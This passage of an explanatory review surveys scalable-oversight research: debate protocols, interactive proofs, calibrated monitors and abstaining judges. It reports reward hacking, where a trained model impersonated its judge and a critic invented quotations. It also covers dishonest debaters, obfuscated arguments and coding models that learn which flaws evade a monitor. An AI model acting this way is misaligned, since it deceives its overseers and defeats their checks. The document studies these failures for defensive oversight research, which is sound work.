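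Without any argument, the judges did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, averaging 4.2 steps, the procedure accepted only 1 of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. These error rates, 4% and 58%, add up to 62%. Guessing would give a total of about 100%, so the judges did better than guessing. But the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results. With another plausible setting, the procedure accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the data didn't show whether two levels were better than one.

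Some errors arose because splitting made a clear text misleading. One false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was supported by quotes calling the characters "kids" and "brats". Details elsewhere in the review showed that they were immature adults, but no short quote could convey this. Ought describes claims that seemed more than 60% likely given the quote but less than 10% given the whole review.

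The judge's context also mattered in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test that broke 399 social media rumours into 1,169 smaller claims. Splitting improved a model's verdicts only when people had picked out the evidence for each small claim. Repeating all the evidence after every small claim didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. The model still read all the pieces in one prompt, so the test shows the value of well-chosen evidence more than the value of judging each piece separately.

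### Splitting the work between models

In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) divided the requirements instead of the input. Each call to a judge model saw all the evidence but ruled on only some of the requirements. For an AI system's attempt to replicate a research paper, judged on 116 requirements, this raised the judge's agreement with experts from 0.60 to 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving a single call the same total budget didn't help.

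Groups of 32 requirements gave an agreement of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one requirement per call. Breaking single requirements into smaller checks usually brought no benefit or reduced accuracy. Gains from splitting also depended on the workload. A strong judge did no better with splitting on clinical trials, which involved only 22 questions each.

Splitting the requirements also made some attacks less effective. In one case, an adversary wrote eight descriptions of the same work and submitted the most persuasive. A judge given all the requirements together accepted 30% of those the work had failed to meet, compared with 4% when the requirements were split. The average reduction over four submissions was smaller, at 9 percentage points. Splitting helped by making the judge examine requirements it would otherwise have skipped. It protected much less against misleading arguments about individual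 requirements, which the judge still read in full.

Solving each subproblem in a separate context can remove misleading cues. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that did this with models that read all their earlier working. The latter could learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the answer throughout training. The separate context hid that value, and the isolated models stayed accurate on much longer problems than those in training. On problems like the training ones, isolation offered little advantage in principle. The cues were accidental, so the result doesn't show how well isolation would work against someone who could put a misleading cue inside the subproblem.

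Splitting inputs doesn't have to make a system less capable. In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), *Recursive Language Models*, a model treats a long prompt as an external object and calls itself on snippets of it. The model could handle inputs more than ten times as long as its normal limit, and on shorter inputs it often did better than a model that read the whole input at once. The method resembles meta-execution, but it is designed for capability, and its snippets don't have to be short enough to check exhaustively.

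These systems succeeded with pieces far larger than the two or three words that developers could test exhaustively. Even a 200-character quote, the length Ought discusses, holds roughly 35 words, so the number of possible quotes is near the 10³⁰ inputs that Christiano thought unsafe. Quotes that short already left out context the judges needed.

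## Can interactive proofs and debate guarantee the verdict on every input?

Developers can test an overseer on every possible input only if inputs are a few words long. An interactive proof gives a worst-case guarantee for much longer inputs. A strong, untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, usually chosen partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. It must accept a true claim with high probability if the prover is honest (completeness), and reject a false claim with high probability whatever the prover does and however powerful it is (soundness).

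Suppose a model multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, and reports the result C. Recomputing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Zhang and colleagues describe a much faster check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The verifier draws a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes about three million multiplications. If C has a wrong entry in column k, switching the k-th number in t between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results. At most one of the two values can therefore make the results equal, so the check detects the error with probability at least 1/2. Twenty independent checks all miss a wrong answer with probability at most about one in a million.

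That bound applies to this particular product even if the model used full details of the method to choose its mistake, as long as it couldn't predict t. Testing the model on a million products would only show that it rarely makes mistakes on products like those.

A guarantee can be worst-case for one kind of error and average-case for the other. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train "self-proving" models, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed verifier. As Zhang and colleagues explain, soundness holds against every prover, but the model's success rate at proving its answers is an average over an input distribution. A model that proves 95% of its answers might fail on every question of one kind, leaving users without verified answers to those questions but still protected from false ones.

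### Human judgment as a black box

The best-known theorem about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE (1992), shows that a verifier running in polynomial time can use a prover with unlimited computing power to check the answer to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. (Polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) But the verifier needs a complete mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for a question such as whether a contract clause is fair.

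Theorists model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. This changes what can be proved, because IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult an arbitrary oracle, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

A second prover solves this problem. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two debaters defend opposing answers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a million-step computation, which sometimes consults human judgment, ends in "yes". She states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the computation contains an error, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half that does. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check. If the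 debaters have unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE this way, and the result still holds when the computation consults an oracle.

A person has to answer at most one question, the one in the disputed step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for these problems the number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

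### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob can win only if he can identify which half contains the error. A debater with unlimited computing power can always do this, but a real model may not be able to. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the resulting obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides can tell is flawed, even though neither can feasibly find the flaw.

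*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from arithmetic. Let x be the product of two very large primes, and let Alice claim that x is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to find that she is wrong. But Alice divides the numbers below x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. To pick a false subclaim reliably, Bob would have to factor x, which is infeasible. If he guesses, the chance that his chosen interval contains a factor falls roughly tenfold with each further split. Obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments.

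Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument in advance. Bob names one step he considers wrong, and a person checks only that step. This works for any computation that takes polynomial time. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the computation itself and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If people always answer the same question the same way, the verdict is right on every input, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

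People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a theorem for an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine improves learning. Alice excludes one study and predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

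This version requires that small changes in human answers have a limited effect on the result: if the probability of each answer shifts by at most s, the probability of a final "yes" must shift by less than Ks. The number of human judgments then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published protocol samples about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem with different constants by computer, so 20 million is not a minimum. Each debate can also wrongly return "yes" or wrongly return "no" up to 40% of the time, and reducing that error rate to 1% by majority vote takes about 130 independent debates.

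The main restriction is that Alice has to produce every step in a form a person could check. For a large code change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The debaters also have to predict human judgments accurately, since they argue about what people would say.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate (2025), Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob has the easier job of assigning a probability to each subclaim instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she considers too high or too low, and the debate continues there. Her reward is proportional to the inconsistencies she exposes in Bob's estimates. At the last level, a person's judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

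In the example with x, Bob could give each interval a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. If she picks an interval without one, Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, or about 1 point after another split, so she earns very little. In general, Bob can make estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth on average. This takes more computing power than Alice uses, but not vastly more. The computing power he needs rises about eightfold with each additional subclaim, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

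An honest Alice can also lose if her conclusion is too sensitive to changes in the subclaims, because Bob can then hide a large error by being slightly wrong about each one. The protocol therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most s, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρs, even if the changes are coordinated. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works and the conclusion needs a majority, ρ is 4. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

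The theorem applies when the debaters have reached an equilibrium, where Bob responds to Alice's strategy almost as well as possible and Alice couldn't do much better given how he responds. Alice then answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5β, but this is an average over questions from the training distribution, not a guarantee for every question. The theorem also requires that Alice almost always have a stable argument and be able to answer all its subclaims. Each requirement can fail on at most a β/ρᵈ⁺¹ share of questions, where d is the number of levels. With β = 1%, ρ = 4 and d = 3, accuracy is above 95% if each fails on at most one question in 25,600.

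If every available argument is unstable, Alice loses even when she is right. Instability can therefore make the protocol reject correct claims, which weakens completeness but not soundness.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to each individual claim, for the same kind of stable arguments. Alice now states which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks one subclaim at random for further debate. Suppose Alice claims that a majority of studies support her and counts two-thirds in her favour, when at most half support her. She has then lied about at least a sixth of all the studies, which is at least a quarter of those she counts. If Bob picks at random from the studies she counts, he catches a lie at least one time in four.

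With d levels, his chance is at least 1/ρᵈ. The figures below are for three levels, assuming that the debate permits such sensitive arguments:

| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's chance in one debate | Debates for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of studies agree, and she needs a majority | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, and she needs all 50 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 576,000 |
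| All 99 steps of a proof must hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | 4.5 million |

Each debate ends in one human judgment. With 99 subclaims at each split, three levels produce 970,299 final claims, so in the first case debate requires 293 judgments instead of 970,299. In the last case, checking every final claim once would take fewer judgments than debating.

Honesty is each debater's best strategy here, whatever the other does. That should make training easier than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only as a black box. Finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries, so a method that needs fewer queries would have to assume something about how people's answers are related.

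### One prover and 459 spot checks

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt these assumptions and use a single prover.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient interactive proof of this kind can cover every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose a conclusion requires 10,000 human judgments to be favourable and the prover lies about one of them. If no judgment can be inferred from the others, the verifier has to check almost all of them to be likely to find the lie. In a debate, the opposing debater would point to the lie.

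Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computation. They call it ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Their simplest protocol works as follows:

1. The prover lists every question that the computation puts to people, with an answer to each, and sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. After that, it can't change an entry without being detected.
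2. The prover gives a short proof that the computation reaches the claimed conclusion if it uses those answers.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. A person answers the selected questions, and the verifier rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the computation is robust to 1% of wrong answers, a prover has to falsify more than 1% of the list to change the conclusion. Each random check then finds a false answer with probability above 1%, and n checks all miss with probability below 0.99ⁿ. To bring that down to 1%,

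n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2,

so 459 checks are enough, whether the list contains 10,000 answers or ten million. With ε = 0.1%, the number rises to 4,603.

The fingerprint protects only against provers with limited computing power, since a prover with unlimited power could forge it. Chen and colleagues also constructed a protocol that is sound against every prover. It needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers.

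Robustness is plausible for a conclusion based on many pieces of evidence, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding it by rephrasing questions or asking several people. It is harder to achieve in security review. If one bad line can create a vulnerability, the verdict that a code change is safe depends on every judgment being right. If one of 10,000 judgments is false, 459 random checks would find it less than 5% of the time. The company with the code reviewer would need overlapping evidence for each part of the change, such as several tests that would all have to miss the same flaw for it to go undetected.

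### When the person checking makes mistakes

The protocols of Brown-Cohen, Li and Chen and their colleagues all define correctness by human answers. Zhang and colleagues instead make a human the verifier and allow for mistakes in checking. They set a target δ for soundness and a target γ for completeness.

Let q be the highest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person performs it correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does so. In the worst case, a badly performed check always passes. A false claim therefore passes one check with probability at most

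1 − c(1 − q).

If c and q are the same for every check, n checks meet the soundness target when [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ ≤ δ. A true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, where a is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer, so completeness requires (ac)ⁿ ≥ 1 − γ. The number of checks must therefore be large enough for soundness but small enough for completeness. The checks don't need to be independent, but the probability bounds for each check must hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation.

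For the conference schedule with 20 requirements, 59 passed checks are enough to meet δ = 5% if the organizer never makes a mistake, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.85%. To also keep the chance of rejecting a good schedule below 20%, ac must be at least 99.6%, which means the model's answer or the organizer's check can fail in at most about one round in 265.

Random checking is also inefficient for such a short list, because checking each requirement once would take only 20 checks. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a schedule with 100 requirements. If the organizer performs 90% of checks correctly, random checking needs 332 passed checks to reach δ = 5%, by which point a good schedule would almost certainly have failed one. If the organizer draws a requirement at random in only a fifth of rounds, leaving the rest for pursuing suspicious answers, the number rises to 1,663.

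Interaction is more useful when each check has a good chance of exposing an error, as in the matrix example. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a product of 20 × 20 matrices, using assumed rather than measured figures for human reliability. The targets are to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time (soundness, δ) and reject a correct one at most 10% of the time (completeness, γ). A person who multiplies the matrices directly is assumed to be right 93.8% of the time, so this method could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five of Freivalds' checks take the same total effort, reduce that limit to 3.3%, and accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time. Four checks would miss the soundness target, and six would miss the completeness target.

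Simulations gave mixed results when one language model, the prover, answered multiple-choice questions and defended its answers, and another, the verifier, accepted or rejected them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers without a revision and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted only 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Its two error rates add up to 107%, slightly worse than the 100% for an overseer that ignores the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on that exam when judging GPT-5.5, accepting 73% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones.

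When Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted it 6% of the time, or 9% if Sonnet also knew that its verifier was a smaller model. None of these simulations used the checks or acceptance rule that the theorems require, so the rates aren't estimates of δ. They show how often a verifier errs in an ordinary conversation with a prover, without those safeguards.

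### How far does "every input" reach?

When human judgment is the oracle, soundness on every input means that the verdict matches what the computation would conclude if people answered all its questions. If people consistently get some of those questions wrong, the protocol can be sound and still return a wrong verdict. Suppose every engineer at the company believes that a dangerous command in a build script is safe. Even if Alice describes the command accurately and Bob objects, the human judge will side with Alice.

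Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results extend to an oracle that is wrong on some questions. Even random mistakes can make an honest debater fail. In the series of 293 debates above, an honest Alice has to win every debate. If judges wrongly reject 1% of true final claims at random, she does so with probability 0.99²⁹³, or about 5%. Allowing a few losses would require more debates to tell honest from dishonest debaters.

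Robustness gives some protection against both kinds of error. If changing up to 1% of the answers wouldn't change a computation's output, and people misjudge fewer than 1% of its questions, the output is the same as with perfect judges, even if people's errors are systematic. This protection is stronger when the prover can't choose the questions. The protocol of Chen and colleagues fixes the computation at the start, but in the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice chooses the subclaims as she goes, so she could steer the debate towards those that people misjudge.

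In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, systematic error would appear as a low value of c. Their bound has to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check, so a success rate averaged over people or tasks doesn't establish it. If people always accept a particular mistake, c is 0 for the check that should expose it, and passing that check provides no evidence.

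The guarantee also applies only to the claim as stated. A schedule can satisfy all 20 listed requirements and still be bad if the organizer left another one out.

### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The debate theorems describe how good debaters would play, but developers have to train models to play that way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't initially know how the judge decides and see only one verdict per question. In some cases, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

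Each wrong verdict can also cause many mistakes by the learner. Let m be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which k wrong verdicts force any learner to make at least on the order of mk mistakes. With m = 20 and k = 10, that is around 200, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where all but k of the labels the learner sees are correct, the number of mistakes can stay close to k when k is large. A small rate of judging errors could therefore lead to a much larger error rate in the trained model, though these are worst cases.

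In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. In the debate version, it also saw a critique from Bob, who was played by the same model and received more reward when Alice received less. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy but not to reward either player.

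The baseline model learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed near its peak for much longer. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model.

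To see whether the players were still learning, Kenton and colleagues matched each one against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice appeared to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and Bob about 25%, and neither showed signs of cycling through strategies. This is consistent with an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one in the theorems. Matches between players from the same run can't reveal a good strategy that neither has tried, which is why the debate-based safety case also needs an exploration guarantee.

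Bob also didn't behave like an honest critic. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often objected to trivial ambiguities in the question. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques that the judge favoured. With a judge that couldn't reason at length, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable, although she also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

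In a further test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He made slow progress, although separate training showed that he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The theorems require that an honest debater can count on winning, which isn't the case with such a judge. Human judges may be easier to persuade of the truth, given the result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

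## Can an overseer be calibrated to a chosen error rate, or pass on what it cannot judge?

A company can limit how often an imperfect overseer misses harm, without improving its judgment, by choosing how easily it raises an alarm. Suppose the code reviewer gives every change a suspicion score, and engineers have collected 999 changes they know are harmful. They have the reviewer score all 999 and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, so that it flags every change scoring at least that high. The chance that it misses the next harmful change is then at most 1%.

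The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the next harmful change is no different in kind from the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places when all are sorted by score, with ties broken at random. The reviewer misses it only if it scores below the tenth-lowest old score. At most nine old changes can then score lower, so it must be in one of the ten lowest places. The chance of landing in one of those places is 10/1,000, or 1%.

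The result holds for any scoring method, even a useless one. If the scores were random numbers, the reviewer would still catch 99% of harmful changes, but it would also flag 99% of harmless ones.

This applies the idea behind conformal prediction to an alarm. Conformal risk control extends it to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the overseer becomes stricter. According to *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, developers choose the most lenient setting at which

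(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. In the example, nine of the 999 old changes score below the threshold, so the left side is 10/1,000. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. As *NL2RCtrl* (2026) notes, the strictest setting must also meet the target on every case. Flagging everything does that here.

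The same formula shows how much data a target requires. Even if the threshold catches all n known cases, the left side is still 1/(n + 1), because the next case could score lower than all of them. So with 999 cases, the company can't certify a miss rate below 0.1% unless the reviewer flags everything, which brings the rate to zero. To certify a miss rate of one in a million, the company would need 999,999 known harmful changes.

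The 1% miss rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, as it was in the experiment on colon-tissue images. With continuous scores, a single set of 999 examples gives a true miss rate above 1% about 46% of the time. Lowering the threshold to the fifth-lowest score in the set keeps the true rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence, but causes more false alarms.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the old and new cases is the same in any order. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this assumption. Harmful code changes may not, because the known ones are those somebody caught, and the subtlest may be missing. A coding model that learns which flaws get low scores breaks the assumption. *CRC-Screen* (2026), which calibrates the miss rate of a screen for hazardous DNA orders, notes that the guarantee needs an additive correction when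 exchangeability fails. If every new flaw scores below the threshold, that correction has to be 99 percentage points.

### Guarantees for groups of inputs

An overseer can stay within the overall limit and still miss most flaws of one kind. If the 999 harmful changes include only ten flaws in build scripts, and these have the ten lowest scores, the threshold misses nine of them.

A per-input guarantee would rule this out, but calibration data alone can't provide a useful one. A change that nobody has seen before might be harmful or harmless, and the calibration data could be the same either way. A method that would flag the change with 99% probability if it were harmful must therefore do the same if it is harmless. This applies to every unseen change, so the method flags almost everything. Avoiding this requires an assumption that links inputs to one another, for example that similar changes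 carry similar risks.

The company can partly solve this by calibrating each group of inputs separately. With a separate threshold for build scripts, the 1% limit holds on average within that group. The limit also holds under some distribution shift. If the miss rate is at most 1% in every group, it is at most 1% for any mix of groups, so the guarantee still holds if build-script flaws surge, as long as the flaws themselves stay similar.

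Someone has to choose the groups in advance, though, and each needs its own data. With ten labelled build-script flaws, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 1/11, or about 9%, and guaranteeing 1% takes at least 99 flaws. Smaller groups give more specific guarantees but need more labelled cases in total, and the overseer can still miss some kinds of flaw within a group more often than the group's limit.

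### Watching an agent step by step

False alarms are harder to control for agents because a monitor may check them after every action. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a run of 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the alarm threshold on whole runs. For each successful run in a calibration set, it records the highest value the evidence of failure reached. It then sets the threshold so that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful runs ever cross it. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes at least 299 successful runs, and with fewer the monitor never raises an alarm.

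Their measure of evidence compares two explanations of the scores that a verifier model has given so far:

M = P(scores so far, if the run will fail)/P(scores so far, if it will succeed).

Suppose the verifier gives low scores to 30% of steps in failing runs and 10% in successful ones, independently at each step. Each low score multiplies M by 3, and each other score multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or 7/9. In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so M doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm that goes off when M reaches 20 will therefore go off in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they last. Three low scores at the start of a run are enough to trigger it, because they bring M to 27.

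Statisticians call such a running measure an e-process. In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate M from a few hundred runs and rely on the calibrated threshold. In tests on six datasets, their method controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the alternatives. On one dataset, stopping unpromising runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

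The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. Developers can bound misses by swapping the two explanations and calibrating on failing runs. The monitor then treats a run as suspect until it has enough evidence of success. This version is more useful for a safety monitor, but it needs labelled examples of the failures that matter.

An e-process also lets people check the evidence as often as they like. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes teams that watch a reliability dashboard and release an agent when the number looks good. Stopping this way invalidates a test with a fixed sample size, but with an e-process the chance of ever issuing a false certificate stays below α. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same property to let auditors choose each test based on earlier results.

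A certificate of this kind doesn't show that the agent is still reliable, because later failures don't revoke it once the evidence has crossed the threshold. In a check of the software for *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a certified process kept its certificate through 340 consecutive failures. Developers therefore need a separate test for deterioration. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses one that doesn't assume independent tasks. Over H tasks, an adversary can cause only on the order of √H failures beyond the permitted rate before the test raises an alarm, so a deployment 100 times as long leaves room for roughly ten times as many excess failures.

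### Recalibrating after every decision

Calibrated Collective Oversight, the feedback method of Overman and Bayati, does without exchangeability by adjusting its strictness throughout deployment. At each step, a main agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U(a). One of them is a fallback, a₀, such as deferring to a person, which the method assumes to be harmless. N weaker overseers q₁ to q_N score the same actions. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's:

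Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + … + |q_N(a) − q_N(a₀)|.

The system takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a). If an action is worth 0.9, the fallback is worth 0.2 and the action's penalty Δ(a) is 1.4, the system chooses the action only if λ is below 0.5. Because the penalty uses absolute differences, it also discourages actions that the overseers rate much better than the fallback. Overman and Bayati took this form from attainable utility preservation, a method for discouraging side effects.

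After each step, the system observes the loss and updates

λ ← λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the target loss rate and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe steps cancel one loss.

Let λ₀ be the starting value and λ̄ the level at which the fallback always wins. After T steps,

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T.

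With α = 5%, η = 0.1, λ̄ = 1 and λ₀ = 0, the second term is 11/T. The bound is 16% after 100 steps and 5.11% after 10,000.

The proof starts by summing the updates, which shows that the average loss equals α plus the total change in λ divided by ηT. Once λ reaches λ̄, the system uses the fallback and incurs no loss, so the update lowers λ. One update can raise λ by at most η, so λ never exceeds λ̄ + η. Substituting that maximum into the equation for the average loss gives the bound.

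The guarantee holds under distribution shift because the proof does not depend on how often any input occurs. Overman and Bayati tested this in a coding experiment by raising the chance of a deliberately flawed patch from 20% to 80% after 100 tasks, then lowering it again after another 100. With a 5% target, the rates of accepted flaws in the three phases were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. Under a majority vote with an adaptive threshold, the rate rose to 18.2% in the middle phase.

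Their main coding experiment used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each task with different amounts of effort, and the most thorough one had a 50% chance of containing a planted flaw. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four other files from the project. The fallback was the lowest-effort patch. Overman and Bayati also ran the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical actions.

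| Target | Flawed patches accepted | Coding tasks solved | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | – | – |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | – | – |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | – | – |
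| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 30.0% |

Meeting a target is weak evidence that the overseers are good, because a system with poor ones can also meet it by taking the fallback more often. A better measure of their judgment is how much useful work the system still does. At the 5% target, the coding system solved 14.3% of tasks, about half as many as without oversight and only 2.3 points more than the fallback alone. In the games, with a 15% target, the average reward was 55.5 in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, compared with 54.0 without oversight, but it fell from 435 to 343 in *Pendragon Rising*.

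The method can only react to losses that someone observes. Losses were easy to observe in the coding experiment because the researchers had planted the flaws. If a loss can take up to D steps to be observed, the bound after T steps rises by D/T. With D = 1,000, the bound after 10,000 steps rises from 5.11% to 15.11%. If engineers never notice half of the flaws, the method keeps the observed rate near 5%, but the true rate can be 10%.

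There must also be a harmless fallback, which isn't always available. A system that defers every decision about an urgent security fix leaves the vulnerability unpatched. In the games, the fallback was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the fallback was harmless by definition.

For every action except the fallback, at least one overseer must give a different score than it gives the fallback. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the fallback, the action's penalty is zero and no value of λ excludes it. If the scores differ only slightly, λ̄ is large and the guarantee takes more steps to become useful. With λ̄ = 10 in the example above, the bound is still above 100% after 100 steps and is 6.01% after 10,000.

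Finally, the company has to tolerate failures while the system adapts. Starting from λ = 0 in the original example, the system could take eleven harmful actions in a row before λ passed 1. A long safe period can make this much worse, because λ keeps falling. After 10,000 safe steps, λ would be −50, and the system could then take more than 500 harmful actions in a row without breaking the guarantee. In the coding experiment, Overman and Bayati stopped λ from falling below zero, which keeps the limit at eleven and leaves the guarantee intact. But in a high-stakes setting, even one harmful action could be too many, and they acknowledge that a long-run rate isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

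### Judges that abstain

In selective prediction, an overseer can pass on some cases so that it is right more often on the rest. The code reviewer, for instance, could have two thresholds. Engineers would set the lower one so that at most 1% of harmful changes score below it, and the upper one so that at most 1% of harmless changes score above it. The reviewer would accept changes below the lower threshold, reject those above the upper one and send the rest to an engineer.

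Both 1% limits apply only to automatic decisions, so the reliability of the other decisions depends on the engineer. The engineer's workload depends on how well the scores separate harmful changes from harmless ones. With random scores, 98% of changes would go to the engineer. Even a good filter can create a lot of work when most inputs are harmless. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter whose 1% false-alarm rate sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day.

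These limits also don't say how often an accepted change is harmful, since that depends on how many harmful changes arrive. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) makes a similar point about question answering, where simply accepting confident answers doesn't generally control the error rate among them. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, control that rate directly for language models that choose the better of two answers. With confidence 1 − δ, their method guarantees that

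P(the judge agrees with most people, given that it gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α.

To choose the confidence threshold, the method starts with the strictest and works down. At each threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the judge's true rate of disagreement with people, and it stops before that limit exceeds α. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 10 of the 200 calibration cases that it decides. The observed rate is 5%, but with δ = 10% the upper limit is about 7.6%, so this threshold would meet a target of 8% but not 7%.

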